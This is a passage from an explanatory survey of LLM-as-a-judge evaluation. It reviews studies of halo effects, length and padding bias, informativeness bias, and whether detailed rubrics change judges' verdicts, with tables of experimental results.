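| Invented details | Non-hallucination: 2.17 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
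| A deleted sentence | Informativeness: 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The most striking result is in the second row, where the judge took well over half of the four possible points off the grammar score, although the altered summaries were still grammatical. Invented details that didn't contradict the source had much less effect on unrelated scores. In the last row, the judge barely lowered even the score that the damage was meant to affect. It also took only 0.20 points off the fluency score for repetition, although the definition named repetition as a fault. The human annotators often overlooked repetition too.

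GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the right score but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained for judging, did worst at both. The unwanted reactions to grammar and contradiction persisted even when the researchers left the criterion blank, and explicit instructions to consider only the named quality helped only slightly and unreliably. These results are the strongest evidence here for the second explanation, because the judges had the definition and the source text, and other faults still affected their scores.

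The judges seem to react strongly to any fault they notice, including faults the criterion doesn't cover. A contradicted fact lowered every score, so the study does not support the simple view that judges care about style and neglect facts. In the Arena-Hard experiment, by contrast, a wrong fact had little effect. Having the source text probably explains part of this difference, because it made the contradiction visible.

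### The halo effect

Psychologists call this pattern in people the halo effect, and they trace its study to work by Edward Thorndike in 1920. A person's scores on separate criteria all follow one general impression. For example, a teacher who finds an essay impressive may give it higher marks for both grammar and argument without examining either closely.

Closely related sub-scores do not prove that a halo exists, because good writers tend to be good at several things. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) therefore used a statistical model from educational testing to predict each sub-score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's strictness and the criterion's difficulty. If essays that score higher than predicted for grammar regularly also score higher than predicted for argument, the judge's sub-scores share something that the essays' quality does not explain. The correlation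 between the prediction errors for different criteria is the measure of halo.

Twelve judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, scored 977 Portuguese school essays on the five criteria of Brazil's national exam. Their average halo was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters had an average of 0.15, but on different essays, in English, with different criteria. When Sunkavalli had judges score two sets of the English essays on the criteria the human raters had used, the result changed direction:

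| Essay set | Judges, middle value (range) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

One of the two human raters had a halo at least as large as any judge's. The human raters' figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, so the measure depends heavily on who else is included. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved. There is evidence that these newer judges have a halo, but no good evidence that it is worse than a trained person's. Hu and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 mixed up criteria more than people did relied partly on raw correlations, though their tests with damaged texts do not have this weakness.

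The essay study contains clearer evidence that a judge adds something of its own. With the same rubric and the same essays, the most lenient and the strictest judge differed by an average of 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although their scores had almost the same correlation with human scores. Since the rubric was the same, the difference must come from the models or the system that ran them. It shows that the two versions differ in strictness, but not that they value different qualities. It also fits the first explanation, since the rubric evidently left room for several standards. Both explanations can apply to the same verdict, because where the prompt leaves a standard open, a habit from training can determine which standard the judge applies.

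### Human labels with the same problem

Researchers usually check judges against human labels, and these can contain a halo too. In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 people scored 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a correlation of 0.94 between the correctness and helpfulness labels in a sample of 90 answers. They gave their judges a correctness criterion paraphrased from the human raters' guideline, under which an answer gets the top score if it includes all relevant facts and has no errors. The human correctness label seems to record something closer to overall helpfulness than to the result of such a fact check.

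The sample is small, but the same correlation appears in the full collection. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report it as 0.943 in *HelpSteer2* and give an innocent explanation. Nearly all the answers were coherent, so helpful answers differed from unhelpful ones mainly in factual accuracy. In an earlier collection with weaker models, the correlation was 0.853.

Correctness and helpfulness scores may also correlate because the raters' instructions define the two in overlapping ways. The HelpSteer2 guidelines are based mainly on those of *HelpSteer* (2023), where the correctness scale also describes how fully the answer carried out the task. A rater who followed that scale would have to give correctness and helpfulness similar scores. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the cause is a halo effect, accurate rating, or overlapping definitions.

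Whatever its cause, the overlap can make a judge that applies a criterion literally appear inaccurate. Three LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.18 to 0.30 with the correctness label. They reached at least 0.58 on verbosity, where the criterion describes an amount of detail that anyone can see in the answer. One possible reason for the low agreement on correctness is that the judges checked facts, as instructed, while the people scored something broader. A judge with a strong halo effect might have matched the label better.

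High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge applied the criterion. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges blind to the quality a label is supposed to measure still reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

### Where the priorities could come from

Preference training is the most obvious possible source of a judge's priorities. A model trained to give the kind of answer that people or other models preferred may also favor such answers when it judges. Feuer and colleagues tested several small models before and after this training. One model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The other two models they compared also scored higher on Arena-Hard and lower on knowledge, though their Arena-Hard gains were smaller. The training preferences came from UltraFeedback,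 which Wang and colleagues describe as a dataset made with models such as GPT-4. The standard Arena-Hard judge was also a version of GPT-4.

So preference training can teach a model to write what a judge rates highly without teaching it more facts. The studies in this section don't show where the judge's own preferences came from, because none of them gave one model the same judging task before and after its preference training.

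Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One of them, Perplexity's Decider, was trained partly on HelpSteer2's labels. Its agreement with the correctness label was 0.49, well above that of the three LLM judges, although all received the same criterion text. The Decider probably did better because it was trained on the raters' scores, which reflect how those raters used the word. It also differs from the other judges in design and underlying model, so the training data may not account for the whole gap.

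Human preferences may not teach a model to value style over substance. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had instructions to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned stylistic matters such as friendliness or politeness. Written reasons may leave out what influenced a choice, as they did for the judges in *The Silent Judge*, but the raters' scores also suggest little preference for length. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness score was 0.08, down from 0.20 in the earlier collection. A model trained on these scores would be unlikely to learn that longer is better, so the effect of preference training must depend on which preferences the developers collect.

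People's preferences and judges' preferences overlap. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard scores and the votes of Chatbot Arena's users. Arena-Hard scores correlated less strongly with two collections of conventional tests, at 0.40 and 0.51. Some of the priorities that seem to be a judge's own may therefore be shared by the public.

A second possible explanation is that a judge prefers text that resembles what it would have written itself. Feuer and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this preference, but they did not test for it themselves. They did test the instruction in the original Arena-Hard prompt that has the judge write its own answer before comparing the others, and removing it hardly changed the results. If judges mainly rewarded similarity to their own answers, removing this instruction might have had a larger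 effect.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a judge's priorities may come from an even earlier source, the text the model learned from. Their judges behaved much the same whether the definition of a criterion was long or short, so the researchers suspect that the models rely on what words such as "fluency" usually mean in that text. They present this as speculation and did not examine any training data.

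Judges from different companies also make the same mistakes, possibly because of shared training. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors that Jev, the other decision model, made on criteria with several score levels. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. On essays by learners of English, Jev and the LLM judges had an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.38 with one another but only 0.18 with the human labels.

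In most of these essay errors, the judges gave lower scores than the raters did. The rubric describes the middle level for grammar as "Some errors in grammar and usage", and trained raters knew how many errors to expect from pupils learning English. The judges lacked that experience and may have compared the essays with ordinary English prose, because of their training or because the rubric didn't specify a comparison.

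Rao and Callison-Burch say that their data cannot separate these causes, and they propose giving the same rubric to people who haven't had the raters' training. If those people also scored the essays too low, the rubric would probably be missing something. If they scored the essays as the trained raters did, the cause would more likely be something the models had learned.

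## The view that longer answers earn their scores, tested with padded and shortened answers

Under the third explanation, much of a judge's preference for longer answers is correct. The first two explain that preference as an error. A longer answer has room for an exception, a next step or a worked example, and readers often need these. In the refund example, Answer B is longer than A because it also explains how to claim the money and when it will arrive. A judge that prefers B for those reasons is responding to its content.

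Researchers can test this view by separating length from information. Padding makes an answer longer without adding anything new. If judges reward information, padding should not raise an answer's score, and removing useful content should lower it. If they reward length itself, padding should raise the score.

### Desirability and information mass

The most developed version of the third view comes from Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. (This is not the team of Hu and Gao, who damaged summaries to test separate criteria.) They start from the win rate, which is the share of questions on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

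quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer to a given question. It reflects qualities such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measure it as conditional entropy, which is higher when the answer is more varied and harder to predict from the question. Repetition adds no information, so they treat three copies of an answer as having the same information mass as one.

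Length does not appear in the formula, so it can raise an answer's quality only by making room for more information. The formula is an assumption. The researchers tested only whether changing each part moved the win rate in the expected direction, and did not estimate how much weight a judge gives each part.

The researchers used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, and had a late 2023 version of GPT-4 write the reference answers and judge the results. GPT-4's ordinary answers have a win rate of 50%, because they compete with answers from the same model. The researchers then asked GPT-4 for answers that were biased, self-contradictory, illogical, offensive or full of broad, unrelated detail, while keeping information mass roughly constant. All of these won far less than 50% of the time. Tripling an answer's length by pasting it three times in a row also brought the win rate below 50%.

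Next, they varied the amount of information by asking for either a brief or a comprehensive answer. The brief answers won 16% of comparisons and the comprehensive ones 66%. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate to 70% and the weaker GPT-3.5's from 15% to 30%, although neither model had changed.

These results fit the third view but do not prove it. The detailed answers had more words as well as more information, so a judge that rewarded either would have preferred them. The copied answers added words without adding information, but a judge could reject them because text repeated three times looks broken. Entropy also doesn't measure whether information is true or useful, so an invented 14-day refund limit can add as much entropy as the real 30-day limit.

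### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu, Song and colleagues' remedy is a modified test called AdapAlpaca. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each question, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The test compares each new answer with the reference in the same range, so a 350-word answer no longer competes with one of 90 words.

The researchers also asked people to compare the answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that three kinds of GPT-4 answer won.

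| Kind of answer | Usual reference: people | Usual reference: judge | Similar length: people | Similar length: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

People also preferred detail, and they rejected the concise answers even more often than the judge did. In this comparison, at least, the judge did not overvalue length relative to human readers. The judge's win rates were 3 to 5 points higher than people's for all three kinds of answer, and matching the lengths reduced the difference to about 1 point.

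However, along with bias, matching lengths removes some of the advantage a detailed answer earned by being informative, because a longer reference also has room for more information. AdapAlpaca therefore shows which model makes better use of a given number of words, but not whether the user needed that many, which someone writing a refund judge would want to know. The ranges are also so wide that the first includes both 40-word and 190-word answers, which may be why the concise answers still won less than a third of the time.

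The modified test is more useful for studying training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, tends to make the model's answers longer. Hu, Song and colleagues tested three sizes of the open model TÜLU 2 before and after DPO. The largest model's answers became 45% longer, and its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual references and by 7.0 points against references of similar length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. For both models, most of the gain remained when the references were similar in length to the answers. The rest may have come from either padding or useful additions.

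The team also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten ranked the detailed answers first and the concise ones last. The researchers call this a length bias, but by their own account of quality, the models could equally be responding to the information in the answers.

In one published case, a user asked whether a rude tweet was offensive. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred an answer of more than 575 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. The question called for a quick decision, so most of the extra discussion didn't help the user.

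### How much people value length

Human preferences for longer answers vary between sets of ratings. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) examined comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers at Anthropic. The workers tended to choose the longer answer. They had no definition of "helpful", so their preference could reflect useful content, a habit of equating length with effort, or both.

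The link is much weaker in the HelpSteer collections. A straight-line relationship with length accounts for 4% of the variation in helpfulness in the first collection (the square of its 0.20 correlation) and less than 1% in HelpSteer2 (the square of 0.08).

The separate verbosity score in these collections lets a rater note that an answer is long without counting its length for or against its helpfulness. This may have helped keep the correlation low, but the collections do not include a comparison group of answers rated without the verbosity score.

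HelpSteer2's low correlation is consistent with the human preferences in Hu, Song and colleagues' test. In that test, raters saw two versions of the same model's answer side by side, and the versions deliberately differed in how much they covered. HelpSteer2 contains scores for individual answers to many different questions, where a long answer may be thorough or rambling. Together, the results suggest that people value additional content in some comparisons but give little credit for length in general.

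Human preferences are also an imperfect standard, because raters in a study do not have to act on the answers they compare. A customer waiting for a refund might find Answer B's extra steps useful or might have no time for them, and a rater has to guess which.

### Repeated lists and an early measure of bias

Zheng and colleagues ran the oldest padding test in this debate. They took answers that contained a list, such as examples of round fruits, lengthened them by repeating items, and checked whether a judge rated the repetitive version higher. According to Saito and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude rated it higher more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. The repetition added no useful information, so rating it higher was clearly a mistake. The test covered only one kind of answer and one crude form of padding.

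For a broader test, Saito and colleagues had a small model, Vicuna, write 100 answers to each of three requests, including one for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders, and they counted a verdict only if both orders gave the same one. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. They recognized that this did not establish a bias, since Vicuna's longer answers may have been better.

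They therefore used the human choices in Bai and colleagues' data as a standard. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer but much less often with those who had chosen the shorter one. The researchers used this difference to measure bias, based on an idea from fairness research called equal opportunity. A judge satisfies equal opportunity, and scores zero, if it is equally likely to choose the answer people preferred whether that answer is the longer or the shorter one. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

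These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a judge that never makes a mistake could get a similar result if the human choices contain errors. Suppose the longer answer really is better in 280 of 400 pairs, and people identify the better answer 75% of the time, whatever its length. The results would then be as follows:

| People's choice | Pairs | Pairs in which people are right | Agreement with a perfect judge |
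|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 240 | 210 | 87.5% |
| Shorter answer | 160 | 90 | 56.3% |

Even with no bias, a perfect judge would have a gap of 0.31, almost as large as GPT-4's score. The gap arises because a human choice that goes against the general pattern is more likely to be a mistake. If the longer answer were better in exactly half of the pairs, the gap would disappear.

The numbers in this example are invented, but Bai and colleagues did often disagree with their workers' choices, so the measure can't show how much of GPT-4's preference was deserved. Comparing the two models is more informative, because random mistakes by a judge would make the gap smaller. GPT-3.5's larger score suggests that length influenced it more.

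### Padded answers and truncated answers

A better test needs pairs of answers in which the researcher knows what the extra words add. *Judging the Judges* (2026), by the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik, has two sets of such pairs. (It shares its title with the 2024 study in which raters had to mark "December" wrong.) Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025.

In the first set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers and an expanded version of each. The expansions added elaboration but no new facts, so the right verdict was a tie. The answers averaged 64 words before expansion and 178 after. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

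The second set contains 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and a copy of each cut to about 40% of its length. No sentence is cut off midway, but the cuts remove real content, so the judge should choose the complete answer.

| Judge | Bias score on expanded answers | Share choosing the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
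| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

A judge that only counted words would score 1.00 on the cut answers, so those results can show that a judge detects information only when combined with results from the first set. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred the complete answers to the cut ones but did not prefer the expanded ones, as the third view predicts. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer answer in both sets, so they may have detected missing content, but they also gave credit for words that added no facts.

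The evidence that Claude prefers brevity is weak. Its score of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one. A judge with no preference that declared no ties would score between about −0.28 and +0.28 in 95% of such tests, and ties would narrow that range. The scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are well outside it.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini's supposedly expanded version was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the bias score measures a preference for the longer text, which was not always the padded one. An elaboration can also help a reader without adding a fact, for example by restating a difficult step in simpler words, so some verdicts for the longer answer may have been reasonable.

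### Padding the worse answer or the better one

Lukassen and colleagues ran the largest and most recent padding test. They used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with one definite answer. GPT-4-Turbo had written two responses to each question for the CALM collection. Both were correct, complete and similar in length, but one was clear and the other was confusing or oddly worded. For a question about the price of a pen, for example, the clear response works out the answer in three plain sentences, while the confusing one reaches the same answer in rambling slang.

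GPT-4-Turbo was then told to pad the responses with relevant but redundant sentences, keeping the style and adding no new information. In the pen example, the padded version of the better response includes phrases such as "interestingly enough" and states the conclusion twice. CALM had padded only the worse response in each pair, while Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better one in a separate test.

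A judge may change its verdict even when it receives exactly the same prompt twice. The researchers therefore sent each original prompt a second time and subtracted the changes they saw there:

changes beyond chance = share of verdicts that changed after padding − share that changed on repetition

For example, GPT-6.1 Sol changed about 20 of every 100 verdicts when the better response was padded. It changed about 1 of 100 when it judged the same responses again, so padding accounts for about 19. The next table gives these changes per 100 verdicts, along with the percentage of verdicts that favored the better response.

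| Judge | Better response chosen, no padding | Worse response padded: changes | Worse response padded: better chosen | Better response padded: changes | Better response padded: better chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 | 16 | 72 | 7 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 2 | 97 | 4 | 95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 3 | 98 | 19 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 1 | 98 | 14 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 1 | 97 | 13 | 85 |
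| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98 | 1 | 99 | 17 | 81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 0 | 98 | 10 | 87 |

In both tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a response more often with padding than without it, whether it was the better or the worse of the pair. This agrees with its results on repeated lists. Padding hardly changed GPT-4o's choices in either test, which fits its near-zero score in Soumik's experiment.

The five judges from 2026 did the opposite of GPT-3.5 Turbo and penalized padding, even though they were instructed to ignore length. Padding the worse response changed 0 to 3 of every 100 verdicts, while padding the better response changed 10 to 19, almost all of them against the padded response.

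CALM's original test could not have revealed this. Imagine a judge that chooses the better response in 97 of 100 pairs but is so biased against padding that it never chooses a padded response. If a researcher pads the worse responses, the judge chooses the better response in all 100 pairs. Only three verdicts change, all for the better, so the judge looks robust and accurate. If the researcher pads the better responses instead, the test exposes the bias, because 97 verdicts change and all 100 are wrong.

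GPT-6.1 Sol shows a milder version of this pattern. Padding the worse response raised the judge's accuracy from 94% to 98%, but only because the padding was on the response it should have rejected anyway.

It is less clear that the five judges were wrong to mark down padding. Lukassen and colleagues still count the padded response as the better one, but the two responses differed mainly in clarity, and redundant sentences make a text less clear. A padded good response might therefore be worse than an unpadded mediocre one. No human raters compared the padded pairs, and the researchers accept that the rewriting may have changed more than intended. Part of this effect may be sound judgement rather than length bias.

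This test is also narrow, because the questions had short, fixed answers and every response was already complete, so no extra sentence could help. Some repetition may be useful in a reply to a worried patient or a beginner. The result does rule out the simple explanation that these five judges give any answer a better verdict for being longer.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight decision models. Padding the better response changed between 2 and 14 of every 100 verdicts. Most of these models also penalized padding, but Clef Flash rewarded it whether it was added to the better or the worse response.

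### Additional information that is wrong or beside the point

Even if a judge penalizes padding, a longer answer may win by adding information that is false or that the user doesn't need. The third view justifies the judge's preference only if the added information makes the answer better.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested this with judges that compare answers to questions about images. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the picture doesn't show the name. The other gives an invented name and claims it is written on a bench. The judge preferred the second answer, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

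The researchers call this preference informativeness bias. They compared how often a judge agreed with people when people chose the more informative answer and when they chose the less informative one. On one collection, GPT-4o agreed 85% of the time in the first case and 26% in the second, a gap of 59 points. A similar comparison of longer and shorter answers produced a gap of 33 points.

When only pairs of nearly equal length were kept, GPT-4o's informativeness gap fell to 45 points. Across four judges and two collections, the gap remained between 26 and 46 points. Length therefore did not explain most of the preference for the more informative answer, and matching answer lengths, as AdapAlpaca does, would not remove it.

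The gap is measured by treating the human choices as correct, as in Saito and colleagues' measure, so errors in those choices could make it look larger. Zou and colleagues did correct labelling errors in the collections before testing their remedy. The gap's size also needs caution because they used GPT-4o, one of the judges, to decide which answer was more informative. The park example does not depend on the human choices being correct or on GPT-4o's decisions.

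They also defined "informative" using four of the five factors in a common judge prompt: helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. They left out the fifth, accuracy. A false but detailed answer can therefore do well on four of the prompt's five factors. If the prompt doesn't say to put accuracy first, a judge could choose the invented park name and still appear to have considered all five.

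The other two explanations apply here too. When the researchers removed the images, the gap grew by up to 19 points, so judges relied more on informativeness when they could not check the facts, which fits the first explanation. But the gap was already large when judges had the image, and some could answer the question correctly themselves. Missing facts can't explain that part of the gap, which looks more like the fixed priorities of the second explanation.

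True information can also mislead a judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on texts such as research reports and scientific surveys, which averaged more than 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer, about 12,000 tokens long, covered software commands and general background at length but included only a few sentences on the orientation problem. The judge Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

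This answer was long because it covered many things the user had not asked about. Its background sections did contain information, so they were not padding in the strict sense. A judge that counted topics, or one that took "depth" and "level of detail" literally, would reward it. A fact's usefulness depends on the question and the reader, so an experimenter can't determine it by measuring entropy or removing repeated sentences.

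### How the effect of length varies with the task

The same judge may prefer long answers in one kind of task and short ones in another. The clearest evidence comes from early studies of GPT-4. Saito and colleagues found that it preferred longer texts in response to creative writing requests. They also cite a 2023 study by Huang and others in which GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when it scored them for faithfulness to the source and for coverage. That preference was strong only when GPT-4 scored one summary at a time, not when it compared two.

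A preference for short summaries makes sense when judging faithfulness, since each additional statement could contradict the source. It makes less sense when judging coverage, because a longer summary can include more of the original. So even when a criterion seems to favor longer or shorter summaries, the judge's scores may not.

In two of Saito and colleagues' three creative-writing requests, GPT-4's preference for the longer answer rose smoothly with the difference in length. In the third, a blog post comparing smartphones, its verdicts varied widely when the lengths were similar. A single correction for length, calculated across all questions, would be too large for some and too small for others.

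Chen, Dong and colleagues also tested whether judges become less accurate as texts get longer. They sorted each of six collections into four groups by length and measured how often four judges matched the human verdict. Accuracy generally fell with length for one set of research reports, for scientific surveys and for reasoning that was checked for a correct final answer. It did not fall for creative writing, and some judges did better on the longer pieces. The effect of length on accuracy therefore differed between tasks, but these results do not show that judges favored long texts in one collection and short texts in another, because the test did not measure preference for length.

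Some judges also score longer answers higher while others score padded answers lower, which makes studies hard to compare. Saito and colleagues used GPT-4 on blog posts and emails in 2023, and Lukassen and colleagues used newer models on mathematics and science questions in 2026. The difference could come from the newer models or the different tasks. It may also arise because Saito and colleagues did not control what the extra words contained. A clean test would give the same judge padded and unpadded answers to several kinds of question.

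### What a drift towards length can still mean

People who say that judgements of "helpfulness" drift towards length may mean that a judge rewards extra words as such. GPT-3.5 did so in three separate tests, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also favored longer answers that contained no new facts. For the five 2026 judges on Lukassen and colleagues' questions, however, extra words counted against an answer.

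They may also mean that the judge's scores rise with length across a collection of ordinary answers. This can happen even if the judge dislikes padding. Suppose a judge gives one point for each useful fact and takes one point off for padding, and it scores four answers:

| Useful facts | Words of padding | Total words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 4 | 50 | 250 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 300 | 6 |
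| 8 | 50 | 450 | 7 |

Total words and score have a correlation of 0.92, although padding lowers the score every time. Someone who saw only the lengths and scores might conclude that the judge rewards verbosity and tell it to prefer shorter answers. That instruction would remove useful facts along with the padding.

The relationship between length and score in the Rwandan health study is ambiguous in the same way, because the answers came from different models and from clinicians, and their content varied along with their length. The penalty for compressed answers in Feuer and colleagues' study has the same ambiguity.

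The third explanation therefore accounts for part of the correlation, but it does not show that the judge's preferences match what the prompt's author wants. Additional information helps only if it is true and the reader wants it, and a judge cannot determine either from the word "helpful". In the refund example, a judge that punishes padding might mark down Answer C for its opening apology. It would still need the company's policy to reject C's false limit, and the author's requirements to choose between A and B.

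## Does a fuller criterion change the verdict?

The first two explanations predict different results when an author adds words to a criterion. Suppose the refund judge prefers Answer B, and the author adds "choose the shortest answer that settles the question." If the judge only lacked information, it should switch to A. If it applies its own priorities regardless of the prompt, it should stay with B.

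Experiments of this kind have produced results on both sides, partly because the added words did very different jobs.

### From a bare prompt to a full rubric

An early test came from Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. They used eight collections of texts that people had already scored, including news summaries, short stories, conversations and step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems. Each judge scored the texts with three prompts:

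- a generic prompt, which asked only for the quality of the response;
- a prompt that added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality", without explaining it;
- a full rubric, which also defined the criterion and described each score. For logicality, a story full of absurdities got 1 and a story that agreed completely with common sense got 5.

The researchers collected 20 scores per text from each judge, averaged them, and correlated the averages with the human scores.

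| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the name of the criterion accounted for almost all of the gain, and the definition and score descriptions added only 0.001. The full rubric most helped Mistral and Llama 3 8B, the two judges with the smallest gains from the name, and it made Phi-3 worse. The name alone improved five of the six judges, which would not have happened if they had applied one fixed idea of quality to every criterion.

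Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the full rubric, the correlation rose from 0.262 to 0.318 on Hanna, a collection of stories scored for qualities such as surprise and empathy, and from 0.273 to 0.340 on TheNextChapter, another story collection. It did not rise on Flask, a set of knowledge and problem-solving tasks (0.409 and 0.408), and it fell slightly on two collections of summaries. Correlations for single criteria changed more. For harmlessness, the correlation was 0.486 with the generic prompt, 0.749 when the prompt named the criterion, and 0.928 with the rubric. For insightfulness, naming the criterion raised the correlation from 0.327 to 0.444, but the rubric lowered it to 0.339.

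Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that a strong judge may not need detailed criteria, because what it learned about quality in training agrees with human judgement. That conclusion fits the qualities they tested, such as fluency, coherence and relevance. These are standard terms in published evaluations, so they probably appeared many times in the model's training data, and a rubric for them mostly repeats what their names convey. None of the eight collections tested private context, such as a company's refund policy, so the small gain doesn't show that judges ignore added text.

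They also calculated perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, without giving the model any criterion. For fluency, perplexity correlated better with the human scores (0.430) than the scores from any of the three prompts did (0.310 to 0.314). A judge could therefore also match human scores for fluency without following its instructions, so the correlation is weak evidence that it used the rubric.

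Sometimes a judge lacks the ability to apply a criterion, however it is worded. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for logical correctness correlated with human scores at 0.68, and Llama 3 70B's at 0.34. The weaker judges regularly rated incorrect solutions as very good, presumably because they could not solve the problems themselves.

Correlation also misses changes in strictness, as it did with the two versions of Claude Sonnet that scored the Brazilian essays. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that most design choices made little difference to a judge's performance, but that judges with similar accuracy could differ greatly in leniency. A company that releases a product only if 90% of its answers pass could therefore reach a different decision depending on which judge it used.

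### Steadier scores and closer agreement between judges

Detailed instructions do have one fairly consistent benefit, which is that they make scores steadier. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured this with a method from educational testing. (This is not the team of Choi and Son, who rewrote Korean users' questions.) Item response theory separates a pupil's ability from the properties of the exam questions. In this study, each text plays the part of a pupil and each version of the judge prompt the part of a question. Every text has a hidden quality θ, and the probability that the judge gives it a score of at least k is

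P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here β is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring at least k, and α describes how sharply the prompt separates texts above β from texts below it. With α = 2, a text one unit above β scores at least k 88% of the time, and a text one unit below it does so 12% of the time. With α = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the judge often mixes the two up.

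The researchers made trivial changes to each prompt, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, and calculated two measures from the fitted model. Instability is how much the spread of quality within each score changes between versions of the prompt, and they accept values below 0.10. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and they want at least 0.70.

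They then tested detailed instructions against short criteria, using a collection of conversations scored for five qualities. Averaged over the five, GPT-4o's instability fell from 0.23 to 0.12 with the detailed instructions, while its reliability barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.68. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash's instability fell from 0.21 to 0.12 and its reliability moved from 0.71 to 0.69. But Llama 4 Scout's instability stayed at about 0.28, and its reliability dropped from 0.72 to 0.64. Changing the scale from three points to five improved reliability more than the detailed instructions did. Reliability for naturalness, coherence and engagingness rose from between 0.57 and 0.87 to between 0.90 and 0.95.

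Choi and colleagues' hidden quality is whatever a judge's scores have in common across versions of the prompt, which need not be the quality the prompt writer had in mind. A judge that consistently scored length could look very reliable. If a rubric made the judge score accuracy instead, both numbers might stay the same even though the verdicts had improved. The study therefore supports only the claim that detail makes a judge less sensitive to how the prompt happens to be worded.

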